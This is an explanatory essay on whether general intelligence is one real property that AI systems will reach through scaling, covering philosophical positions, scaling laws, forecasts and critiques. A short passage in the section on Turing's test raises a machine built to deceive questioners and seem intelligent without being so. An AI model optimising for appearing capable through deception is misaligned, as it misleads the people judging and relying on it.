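# Is general intelligence one real thing that AI will reach whether or not anyone aims at it?

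## The question and the terms it needs

General intelligence is competence across many different kinds of mental task, including new ones. People who study or build artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether this competence is a single property. Some say it is, and that systems can have more or less of it. On this view, a chimpanzee has more than a frog, an adult has more than a toddler, and a big enough computer program could have more than any adult. Others say that "intelligent" only means "good at what people value", so someone who ranks frogs, toddlers and programs by intelligence is applying human priorities to them, not measuring any one thing they all have.

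The disagreement has practical consequences because several companies say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with general intelligence. Most people judge such a system against human performance, though there is no agreed definition of AGI. If general intelligence is one real property, and large learning systems acquire it as they grow, then a firm could build AGI while trying only to make a better coding assistant. If "intelligence" is only a word for ranking, asking when machines will reach it makes little sense, and a forecaster would have to ask about one ability at a time. Some people take a middle position, that intelligence is a useful summary of abilities that tend to go together, good enough for rough comparisons but unreliable for fine ones.

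The argument about AI borrows terms from an older one in philosophy. In July 2023, a critic on Twitter accused believers in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems, of Platonism. Scott Alexander (2023) denied the charge in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*. The dispute resurfaced in December 2025, when the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagreed in public about whether human intelligence is general at all. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* mentions their exchange. The dispute resurfaced again in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and the company's president said he personally believed the model had reached AGI, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

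### Platonism and nominalism

Physical strength is an easier case than intelligence, and people can take the same positions on it. Someone who lifts heavier weights than her neighbour usually has a firmer grip too, and usually wins at arm-wrestling. We say that she is stronger, but it is less obvious what, if anything, "strength" refers to beyond the lifting, gripping and wrestling.

In philosophy, platonism is the view that abstract objects exist. Balaguer's *Platonism in Metaphysics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes these as objects outside space and time that are neither physical nor mental and that cause nothing. The number 3 is the usual example. Many platonists think properties are abstract objects too. On their view, redness exists in addition to all the red balls and red houses, and would exist even if nothing were red. A platonist about strength would say that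 strength exists in addition to all the strong people.

Hardly anyone in the dispute over AI needs to mean platonism in that strict sense. An abstract object of this kind has no effects, so it could not lift a barbell or raise a test score. Critics who accuse believers in an intelligence explosion of platonism use the word more loosely, for the view that intelligence exists as one definite thing, independent of human interests and of the tests people use for it. Philosophers have a closer term for some versions of this view, immanent realism, which holds that properties are real but exist in the physical things that have them, as redness exists in a red ball. Platonism about strength, in the looser sense, would be the belief that there is always a fact about whether a particular weightlifter is stronger than a particular rock climber, even if the weightlifter does better on every test of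 lifting and the climber on every test of grip.

Nominalism also has a philosophical sense and a looser one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nominalism in Metaphysics*, Cowling and Giberman distinguish two main varieties of philosophical nominalism. Some nominalists deny that there are universals, which are single properties that many things share in full, and others deny that there are abstract objects of any sort. Both have to explain how two apples can be alike in colour without appealing to a redness that both apples have. In the looser sense, nominalism about intelligence is the view that "intelligence" is only a label people apply to various abilities. Someone who holds the same view of strength would say that people group lifting, gripping and wrestling under one word because they have long needed help with carrying and fighting, and that creatures with other needs would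 have grouped them differently.

The philosophical sense of "nominalism" is easily confused with the looser one. A philosopher who rejects all universals can still accept that good lifters tend to have a good grip, and can accept every correlation that psychologists report between mental tests, because she is disputing what a property is. A nominalist about intelligence may have no opinion on that question, and may believe in numbers and redness while thinking that the word "intelligence" doesn't name a single thing.

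### Natural kinds and reification

A natural kind, such as gold, is a grouping that reflects how the world is organised and not only how people sort it. A chemist who learns that a lump of metal is gold can predict its density, melting point and resistance to rust. Khalidi (2024), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, contrasts such kinds with "round and green things", a class that includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, which have nothing else in common. Knowing that something is round and green doesn't help predict its other properties. So a reasonable way to test whether general intelligence is a natural kind is to see whether knowing that a person or program has it helps predict anything that isn't already part of the definition.

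Two features of natural kinds matter for machines. First, human involvement does not stop a grouping from being a natural kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* counts synthetic chemical elements among the candidates, and Khalidi points out that marriage is a convention, yet in many societies unmarried men differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment. Second, a kind does not need a sharp boundary or an essence that every member shares. On the account Khalidi finds more plausible, the members of a kind have a loose cluster of properties that occur together because some causal process links them. Strength might be such a kind, with age, hormones and exercise linking its properties.

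Philosophers dispute whether intelligence is a natural kind. Serpico (2018), in *What kind of kind is intelligence?*, argues that general intelligence, as psychologists usually conceive it, does not mark a real division in the mind. He finds problems with the looser cluster account too, and concludes that nobody needs to treat intelligence as a kind in any sense. A mixed answer is also possible. Khalidi mentions the suggestion that "memory" is too broad to be a natural kind, while memory for events and memory for facts may each be one. Someone could say something similar about intelligence and the narrower abilities that people include in it.

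A definition can also make the question impossible to answer. If a psychologist defines intelligence as whatever IQ tests measure, her tests cannot fail to measure it, so we learn nothing from their success. Khalidi reports that critics find such definitions circular, because without an independent way to identify intelligence, nobody can tell whether the test is a good one.

Reification is the mistake of treating a label or a statistical summary as if it were a thing with causal powers. Warne (2020), in *IQ Does Not Correspond to Brain Anatomy or Functioning*, identifies the charge of reification as one of the main arguments of *The Mismeasure of Man*, the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's attack on intelligence testing. Jensen (1982), a psychologist who defended such testing, summarised the charge as the claim that testers had turned an abstract concept into a "unitary thing" and then ranked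 people by how much of it they had. Gould drew on the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill's warning that people tend to believe "whatever received a name must be an entity or being" (quoted in *The Real Error of Cyril Burt*, a commentary on one of Gould's chapters).

Suppose a gym coach averages measurements of each member's lift, grip and jump into a strength score. The score is useful for sorting people into classes. But if the coach then says that a member has a firm grip because her score is high, he has reified the score, since he calculated it partly from her grip. Inferring a real thing from a summary is not always a mistake, though. Gregor Mendel inferred hereditary "factors" from the proportions of different pea plants in his garden, and biologists much later found the physical material that carries them. Accusing someone of reification therefore means claiming that no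 real thing lies behind the summary, or at least that the person has given no reason to believe in one, and that claim needs its own evidence.

### Language models, scaling and benchmarks

Most of the AI systems in the dispute are large language models. Such a model is a network of simple calculating units, and the strengths of the connections between them are numbers called parameters. A training procedure gives the network passages of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Nobody writes rules of grammar or arithmetic into the network. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, notes that predicting the next word nevertheless requires a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. Developers usually then train the model further, for instance to follow instructions or finish long tasks.

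Scaling means improving a model by using more computation, more data and more parameters, with the method largely unchanged. Fried reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra came from the company's largest-ever training run, which used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculating. OpenAI also said that other models had a significant role in supervising the training, a first for the company, so whether a method is "largely unchanged" is a matter of degree.

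A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. In ARC-AGI-3, a system plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of the games. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard set-up, and that the same model scored 99.9 per cent when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. A benchmark score therefore depends on the set-up as well as the model. Like the psychologist with her IQ test, anyone who wants to infer from the score how much general intelligence a model has needs an independent reason to think that the tasks measure it.

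Generality also differs from level of performance. Musser's example is the pocket calculator, which beats any human at arithmetic and can do nothing else, whereas the first large language models wrote poorly but could attempt almost any task given to them in words.

### Four separate claims

Arguments about whether AI will "reach" general intelligence often run together four claims:

1. Mental abilities go together: whoever is better at one tends to be better at the others.
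2. One underlying cause explains why they go together.
3. That cause comes in measurable amounts.
4. Learning systems, or an industry with other aims, will arrive at general intelligence anyway.

A person can accept that abilities are correlated but doubt that they have a single cause. Arm strength and leg strength are correlated, for reasons that include youth, health, hormones and time spent in the gym. Alexander gives a similar list for mental tests, which includes schooling, childhood nutrition and exposure to lead. Each of these affects many abilities at once, so together they could produce a correlation without any single thing called intelligence. Whether abilities are correlated also depends on the group being considered. They might be correlated among people but not among machines, and they plainly are not if the machines include calculators and chess programs.

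A single cause also doesn't have to come in amounts. When the lights, the fridge and the router in a house all go off together, the cause may be one tripped switch, and a switch is either on or off. Some people might think of general intelligence like that. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, suggested to Musser that language is a special task, and that mastering it opens the way to a much broader capacity. Someone could read this as describing a threshold that a system either has or hasn't crossed, and so think it meaningless to say that one system has twice as much general intelligence as another.

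Even if intelligence is a measurable quantity, it does not follow that anything will acquire a lot of it without trying. Running speed is measurable, yet turtles are still slow after more than two hundred million years of evolution. Similarly, a psychologist might be sure that human intelligence is one measurable thing and still expect firms that train models for narrow, profitable jobs to end up with narrow models.

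The claim that general intelligence will arrive anyway could also be true even if the other three were false. A farm labourer who spends years digging, carrying and climbing will probably become strong all round without aiming to, even though strength may be only a convenient word for what his muscles can do. Similarly, a software company might train its models to draft contracts, then prepare tax returns and lay out circuit boards, because customers pay for each, until the models can handle most kinds of mental work. But general intelligence includes competence at new tasks, which a long list of trained skills does not guarantee. Anyone who expects general intelligence to arrive this way would also have to argue that most new tasks are combinations of old ones, or that practice on many tasks makes a system better at learning the next.

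Neither the labourer nor the company depends on Platonism. Alexander says the same of the intelligence explosion, which he thinks requires intelligence to exist only in "the normal fuzzy way that all concepts exist". Platonism also does not imply that general intelligence will arrive. Balaguer observes that platonists would typically accept that there is a property of being a four-hundred-storey building, although no such building exists. Someone could likewise firmly believe that general intelligence is a definite thing and still expect that no machine will ever have it.

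The claim that AI will reach general intelligence whether or not anyone aims at it has two versions, which need different evidence. The first is that a large enough network trained on enough varied material will become broadly competent, whatever its training task was. The second is that firms pursuing sales might get there by trying one method after another, even if scaling alone fell short. Recent history is not a clean test of either version because some of the leading companies are aiming at AGI, a term that OpenAI's charter defines, as Business Standard notes. If one of these companies succeeds, that will not show that AGI would have arrived without anyone aiming at it.

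## The case that general intelligence is real and scaling reaches it

The best-known arguments that scaling will produce general intelligence start from the record of AI research and don't depend on a theory of what intelligence is. Their proponents think one kind of learning process can produce every mental ability, given enough computation and varied experience. If they are right, general intelligence roughly qualifies as a natural kind, because a single causal process would link the abilities, and anyone who ran it on a large enough scale would get them together.

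### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on programs that learn by trial and error, made the historical argument in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin".

His first premise is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so a researcher who looks slightly beyond the length of a usual project can count on having vastly more of it. His second is that researchers usually plan as if the supply were fixed, and compensate by building their own knowledge of the problem into the program. This helps at first, but the gains level off, and the hand-built parts make it harder to use extra computation. Simpler methods that can use it then overtake these programs.

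Sutton gives four examples. In 1997 a chess computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Programs for the board game Go succeeded about twenty years later by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced programs that looked for edges and cylinders with networks that learn what to look for. Sutton concludes that people should build in only the methods a system needs to make discoveries, which he takes to be search and learning.

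Sutton picked these cases himself, and he doesn't count the ones where hand-built knowledge remained competitive. A general method also need not produce general intelligence. The search method that beat Kasparov works for many games, but the machine that used it could only play chess. Someone could accept the bitter lesson and expect it to produce a superb chess program and speech recogniser that have nothing in common except the way people built them. Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", which suggests he doesn't see intelligence as one simple thing. To get from his lesson to general intelligence, we need a reason to think that a single system will pick up many abilities.

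### One training task, many abilities

The essayist Gwern offered such a reason after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. This language model had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from the internet. Yet it could do some arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples of each task. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern took this as support for an old and unpopular idea, that intelligence is just "simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences" on a huge scale.

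His argument goes roughly like this:

1. What people write depends on grammar, facts, logic, cause and effect, and what other people are thinking.
2. A system that keeps getting better at predicting such writing must eventually model all of those things.
3. Training pushes a network towards whatever improves its predictions, beginning with the easiest patterns.
4. When the text is plentiful and varied enough, learning a general rule works better than memorising examples.
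5. So a large enough network, with enough text, will acquire the abilities that the writing depends on.

Gwern illustrates the third step with the number of bits a model needs to encode each character of English. The better the model predicts the text, the fewer bits it needs. Random guessing takes 8 bits. A network that has learned that "e" is more common than "z", and roughly how often spaces occur, needs about 5. Once it learns which words exist, it needs 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the sentences it writes begin to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2, short passages sound human. People need about 0.7 bits on the same prediction task.

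Most of what we would call understanding has to fit into that last small stretch. If a story is about a woman called Janelle, a network that always continues with "she" will sound much more sensible than one that picks "he" or "she" at random. But the difference is a single letter, and Gwern estimates it at less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of who is dead, or who is plotting against whom at a dinner party, affects the average even less. He infers that the last and hardest improvements in prediction demand the most intelligence.

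The fourth step is that a network with enough data wouldn't simply memorise everything. Gwern guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a procedure for addition would take up, so memorising takes less space when there is little data. The internet contains so many sums that learning the procedure takes less. Experiments with video games show a similar pattern. Programs that trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels one by one and got worse at others, while programs that trained on thousands began to cope with new levels.

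Gwern admits he had never found this argument convincing, and compares it to a magic trick. The second step describes what a perfect predictor would need, but doesn't show that any real network will become one. Training might require more text than exists, or the network might go on absorbing facts without learning to reason. He changed his mind because GPT-3 kept improving at the rate predicted from smaller models.

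Gwern also separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. In the strong version, once researchers have a design that they can enlarge freely, enlarging it will produce more sophisticated behaviour. In the weak version, researchers must still invent an algorithm for each part of the mind, and can then scale up each one. He attributes the weak version to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, whose head, Demis Hassabis, regards brains as general learners. Both versions treat the human mind as a scaled-up animal mind. Gwern says that for DeepMind, once somebody has built an AI as capable as a rat, human-level AI "is just more so".

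### What the scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's prediction error to the resources that went into training it. For models of GPT-3's family, *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

L is the loss, which measures the model's prediction error on text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. C is the computation used in training, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does 10^15 calculations a second. The formula gives a loss of 2.57 when C is 1, and the exponent, −0.048, sets how quickly the loss falls as C grows.

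Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation. The formula loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048, where C is computation in petaflop/s-days, gives a loss of 1.73 for that amount and 1.24 for a thousand times as much. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct token rises from about 18 to 29 per cent.

So a thousandfold increase in computation reduces the error by 28 per cent, and a tenfold increase by about 10 per cent. Halving the error takes almost two million times as much computation. The formula can't hold for ever, since it would eventually bring the loss to almost nothing, and nobody can predict English that well. Gwern's figure of 1.24 is conditional on the trend continuing to that point.

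The law also doesn't predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss. Gwern asks what a model with a loss of 1.24 could do, and answers "I don't know". Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model can lower it by learning more football results or by learning to reason. In his May 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he adds that a model will memorise a vast number of facts before reasoning becomes worth learning, because facts help with prediction far more often.

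Benchmarks raise the same difficulty. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, which projects the scores of future models from those of eight models of different sizes, warns that the scaling laws don't directly predict these scores, because the benchmark tasks differ from the training task. Gwern's forecasts suggest that particular abilities are hard to predict. In 2022 he wrote that "the curves have not bent", but he also predicted that the largest vision models would stop falling for adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool them. In a 2025 note he marks that prediction as "not yet proven".

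### From lower error to more intelligence

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described scaling in terms of intelligence rather than error. In *Three Observations*, a blog post of February 2025, he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By resources he chiefly meant training computation, data and inference computation, which a model uses while answering a question.

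On a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount. If going from $10 million to $100 million buys one step in intelligence, the next step costs another $900 million. Altman, who was running a company that needed investors to agree with him, thinks two trends outweigh this rising cost: the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold each year, and each further step in intelligence is worth much more than the last.

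Altman's claim is closely related to the scaling law. In logarithms, the formula is log L = log 2.57 − 0.048 log C. If we define a model's intelligence as minus the logarithm of its loss, then intelligence rises linearly with the logarithm of computation. But we could have chosen a different function of the loss, and nothing in the law favors this one. Altman names no unit, so it isn't obvious how to check his claim, or whether intelligence can be measured on such a scale at all. He also expects AI software engineers to be "great at some things but surprisingly bad at others", and a single number wouldn't show that unevenness.

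Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, used similar reasoning to set a date. In "From GPT-4 to AGI", the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by the end of 2027. Believing this, he wrote, "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". He measured growth in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. The computation used to train leading models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms were adding roughly as much again. He combined the two as "effective compute", which had grown by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He thought this growth had taken models from the ability of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He expected about five more orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, and therefore another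 jump in ability of the same size.

The growth of computation is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and anyone can check this against estimates of how much computation each model used. The school ages are an analogy, which Aschenbrenner calls "highly imperfect". A preschooler can't summarise a news article, and a high-school student, unlike GPT-4 by itself, can remember last week. Even if we accept the analogy, one jump of that size doesn't guarantee another.

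He also warned that a shortage of training text might break the trend. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, and a large archive of the web held only about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Repeating the same text helps only for a while. Unless researchers found ways to learn more from less text, he saw "a very real chance things stall out".

### How the extrapolation has fared

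The end of 2027 is more than a year away, so it is too early to judge the main forecast. Up to mid-2025, AI investment and chip production stayed close to Aschenbrenner's figures. The results for training runs were more mixed. Some leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps a third to a half of the computation his trend implied. Revenue, a rough sign of how much useful work the models do, has lagged too. He expected it to reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and an estimate from March 2026 put the best figure at about $60 billion.

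*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, a post from June 2026, rates three of his major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The prediction rated wrong, that open-source models would fade, has little bearing on whether scaling produces intelligence. The scorecard is weak evidence either way, because its author says AI probably generated more than 30 per cent of the text.

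GPT-6 Astra is better evidence that models have kept improving. Its success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is hard to explain by memorised answers, and is the kind of result one would expect if Gwern and Aschenbrenner are right. But OpenAI had also changed how it supervised the training, and the score depended partly on the set-up, so the improvement may not all come from more chips.

### Doubts among researchers

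The main objection to this case is that it assumes its most important step, that lower prediction error leads to competence across many kinds of task, including new ones. Researchers have measured how error falls as computation grows, but they haven't measured any law linking lower error to such broad competence. Although Gwern's argument makes that step plausible, a network could keep improving its predictions for a long time and remain poor at anything its training text rarely covers.

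Many researchers share the doubt. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for AAAI (2025), a report on the future of the field. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 per cent of those who answered thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. According to TechSpot, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel behind the report, told New Scientist that the vast investments in scaling were misplaced.

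The 76 per cent may come from far fewer people than the survey's 475 respondents, because not everyone answered every part. Only a little over half took the questions on reasoning, for example. About two-thirds of respondents gave a university as their main affiliation, and 19 per cent gave a corporate research laboratory. Companies train the largest models, and academics may not have seen their unpublished results, but academics also have less to gain or lose financially from the answer.

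Symbolic AI works with explicit rules and logic, and 61.8 per cent of those who answered a question about it thought it would have to supply at least half of the techniques for human-level reasoning. Sutton would presumably say that they are repeating the old mistake of building in how people think they think. The panel would reply that language models produce plausible reasoning that may be wrong, whereas formal methods can guarantee correctness, which matters to someone checking the design of a computer chip. Both could be right, since people reason without such guarantees most of the time and we still call them intelligent.

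### Scaling, and scaling alone

Defenders of scaling can also say that the survey's "current approaches" were already changing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Developers have used it to train models to write out long reasoning and correct it before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had raised one model's score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, without any further training on ordinary text.

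Sutton's lesson covers both techniques because they turn computation into better answers. Reinforcement learning is a kind of learning, and trying out lines of reasoning is a kind of search. Altman's list of resources already includes inference computation. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that GPT-4 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, or about a few minutes of human thought, and that using millions of tokens would be like working for months. He cited an experiment with the board game Hex, in which a small program matched one with ten times the training computation by using about sixteen times as much computation during play.

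This is a good reply to the claim that progress must stop when developers run out of internet text to train on, but it has two weaknesses. Reinforcement learning needs a score, which is easy to provide for a sum but difficult for a legal strategy or a friendship, so the gains may be concentrated in subjects where a program can check the answer. And if every new technique that uses computation counts as scaling, then no technique's failure can count as evidence against the hypothesis.

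Aschenbrenner claims that scaling will reach general intelligence, not that scaling alone will. He expects about half of the growth in effective compute to come from better algorithms, and he expects further gains from what he calls "unhobbling", such as giving models tools and room to reason. Gwern's strong hypothesis is close to the claim that scaling alone is enough, at least once researchers have found the right design. Survey respondents also judged something close to that claim, so a respondent could have answered "very unlikely" and still agreed with most of what Aschenbrenner wrote.

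One of Aschenbrenner's own examples shows why the difference matters. In 2021, researchers released MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, and the best models solved about 5 per cent of them. The researchers wrote that solving the rest through larger budgets and more parameters would be impractical, and that the field would probably need new algorithms. The best score reached 50 per cent by mid-2022 and was above 90 by 2024. Aschenbrenner uses this to show that the sceptics were wrong, and they did misjudge the speed. But he also credits a new technique, having models write out their reasoning, with improving results on mathematics problems as much as a more than tenfold increase in effective compute. So the researchers may have been partly right that new algorithms were needed.

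If scaling alone were enough, a company could reach general intelligence by buying more chips to improve a product. If general intelligence also requires new techniques, somebody has to look for them. Whether a company trying only to sell a better coding assistant would do that depends on what its customers want.

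## The case that "intelligence" is a human-centred word

Some critics object to the word "intelligence" itself. They think that when someone calls a machine intelligent, we learn at least as much about the speaker as about the machine. By contrast, people who argue about scaling usually treat intelligence as something a machine can have more or less of, even if they doubt that language models will get much more of it.

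Some people who call "intelligence" a human-centred word argue that whether a thing is intelligent depends partly on who is observing it. Others say that the word covers many abilities with nothing in common, or that it reflects its users' values and has a history of being used to rank people. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the rest, and they have different consequences for AI.

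### What depends on the observer

In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote a report called "Intelligent Machinery" for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In its last section, "Intelligence as an emotional concept", he wrote that how far we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. He added that we aren't tempted to think something intelligent if we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if there seems to be little plan behind it.

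Turing then described an experiment in which a judge plays chess against another person and against a "paper machine", someone who works out each move by following written rules, as a computer would. Turing had tried something similar, and thought the judge might find it quite hard to tell the opponents apart. In 1950 he extended the idea to conversation, in the game now called the Turing test. A questioner exchanges messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and has to work out which is which.

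Philosophers disagree about what success in this game would mean, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* describes three answers. On the behaviourist view, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if you think. On the inductive view, success is evidence that the machine imitates or duplicates the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot defends a third view, that thinking is response-dependent, meaning that a machine thinks if, in the game, we react to it as a thinking thing.

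Colour is a common example of response-dependence. On such theories, a tomato is red if it looks red to people with normal eyesight in normal light. Similarly, on Proudfoot's criterion, a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average questioner who can raise almost any subject. She says "if" and not "only if" because Turing allowed that an intelligent machine might fail the test. She also limits the criterion to the actual world, which excludes an imaginary machine that looks up every reply in an impossibly large table.

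Turing's remark doesn't by itself support so strong a claim. He was writing about what we regard as intelligent. A hiker's training also affects whether she regards a mushroom as poisonous, but not whether it is. Proudfoot argues from the design of the game. If Turing only cared about the machine's abilities, he could have set it problems, but he asked whether a questioner would make the right identification. Other scholars think he called intelligence "emotional" to warn against prejudice. He did encounter prejudice, and he dismissed some objections to thinking machines as "purely emotional".

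The roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots out of layers of simple behaviours, each of which connected the robot's sensors directly to its movements. No part of the robot had an overall plan, but its behaviour looked coherent to someone watching. Brooks argued in 1991 that the observer was attributing central control to a robot that had none. He thought people were also less centralised than they feel. One of his examples was a brain-damaged man, known as TOB, who could talk about a dolphin's habitat and its role in the US military when he saw a picture of one. When someone asked him in words what a dolphin was, he thought it was a fish or a bird.

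Brooks's argument is about what causes intelligent behaviour, and it doesn't make the behaviour itself a matter of opinion. A flock of starlings has no leader, but the direction it turns is still a fact. Similarly, a robot that can cross a crowded room without hitting anyone has that ability however its program works. The argument does weaken the case for a single underlying cause, because it shows that organised behaviour need not come from one central faculty.

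### Colour and poison

Even if Proudfoot is right, intelligence could still be real, and some opinions about it could still be better than others. A shopper can misjudge whether a tomato is ripe because he is colour-blind or because the lamp above it is green. Turing thought it absurd to decide whether machines can think by taking a Gallup poll. He also designed the game to limit bias. The questioner can't see the machine, so she won't mark it down for what he called an inability "to shine in beauty competitions". Because she questions a person at the same time, any tendency to attribute minds too readily should help both contestants about equally.

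Whether something is poisonous depends on who eats it. An amount of chocolate that a child could safely enjoy can kill a small dog, whatever anybody believes about chocolate. Intelligence might similarly be relative to a set of goals and surroundings. If so, "how intelligent is it?" would be an incomplete question until we specified them, but it would then have a true answer.

Both comparisons count against Platonism in the looser sense, but neither shows that intelligence is a natural kind or that the word is only a label. Cyanide and snake venom are both poisonous but chemically very different, so someone who learns that a substance is poisonous has reason to keep it away from children but can't predict its melting point. Response-dependent intelligence could likewise be real and let us predict little about a machine except how people will react to it.

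Intelligence also lacks the stable observer that makes colour easy to agree on. Proudfoot relies on average questioners who aren't experts on machines, but average people get used to machines. Turing noticed that when a machine does something that once seemed to need thought, people decide that its method is "really rather base" and refuse to call it thinking. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, quoted in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, compared the arrival of chatbots to the sudden appearance of a space alien that could talk to us "in an eerily human way". Someone who has used chatbots for three years may be harder to impress. So the same program might count as intelligent with questioners from 1950 but not with questioners from 2026, and we would need a reason to prefer one group.

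If people's reactions determine whether a machine is intelligent, a company could build an intelligent machine without aiming to, since it already tries to improve its customers' reactions. Critics of Proudfoot's reading object that, on her criterion, engineers would do better to build a machine that deceives than one that learns. A long conversation on any subject makes simple tricks harder to sustain. But a machine could still improve faster at seeming intelligent than at unfamiliar tasks, and general intelligence includes competence at those tasks.

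### Many abilities under one word

The claim that intelligence has no common core owes much to Ludwig Wittgenstein. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he asked what all games have in common. Some have no winner, some depend on luck rather than skill, and a child throwing a ball at a wall has no opponent. He found no feature that every game shares, only overlapping similarities, which he called "family resemblances" because some relatives share a nose and others a walk. "Intelligence" may be a family resemblance word too. A translator, a chess champion, a nurse who can calm a frightened patient and a crow that uses a stick to reach food could each resemble some of the others without all sharing one ability.

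Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, used the phrase "suitcase word" for a term, such as "consciousness", into which people pack many different mental processes. He wanted to explain each process separately, whereas Wittgenstein thought that words like "game" work perfectly well as they are. Minsky also suggested that "intelligence" is our name for whichever problem-solving processes we don't yet understand, which is close to what Turing had said about predictable machines.

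The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, telling Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural" (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*). She argues that different problems require different abilities, and no single type of intelligence can do everything. Steven Pinker, also a psychologist, says there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments" in a debate about scaling that begins *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more ...*. He expects better and better gadgets, but no AGI. Yann LeCun also thinks human intelligence is specialised rather than general.

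General intelligence, in the sense of competence across many kinds of task, doesn't require a single faculty that can do everything, so Gopnik and Pinker's good argument against such a faculty doesn't rule it out. Decathletes compete in ten events without having one skill that wins them all. The argument would be stronger if mental abilities interfered with one another, as the bulk that helps a shot-putter slows him down over 1,500 metres. Then a system could become broadly competent only by being mediocre at most things.

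*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* takes a position between Gopnik's and Platonism. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and denies that this is "a unified capacity" or that anyone can reduce it to one number without making arbitrary choices. On this account, we should expect even the most capable AI systems to fail sometimes at tasks that look obvious to us. Neither such a failure nor a brilliant score on an IQ test is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

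Critics of general intelligence tend to overlook that, in Wittgenstein's comparison, members of a family look alike because they are related. No one nose or walk is common to the whole family, but the resemblances have a common cause. Similarly, a fever, a rash and a cough have little in common as symptoms, but measles can cause all three. So even if intelligent acts share no feature, one process might produce them all, and we can't find out whether it does by thinking about how people use the word "intelligence".

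### Arguments that more evidence may not end

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the idea of an essentially contested concept. Democracy and art are standard examples. People who dispute whether something is art can speak good English, know every fact about it and still disagree, because calling something art both describes and praises it.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applies this to AGI. He argues that intelligence is a term of approval, that it has many parts, that its meaning shifts with new cases, and that rival groups use it knowing that others dispute it. He compares three recent approaches to AGI. One looks at how well and how widely a system performs, another at whether its abilities match those of a well-educated adult, and the third at how efficiently it learns new skills. "These are not three estimates of one quantity,"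 he writes. "They are three quantities." He therefore predicts that better AI systems won't by themselves end the argument about whether AGI exists.

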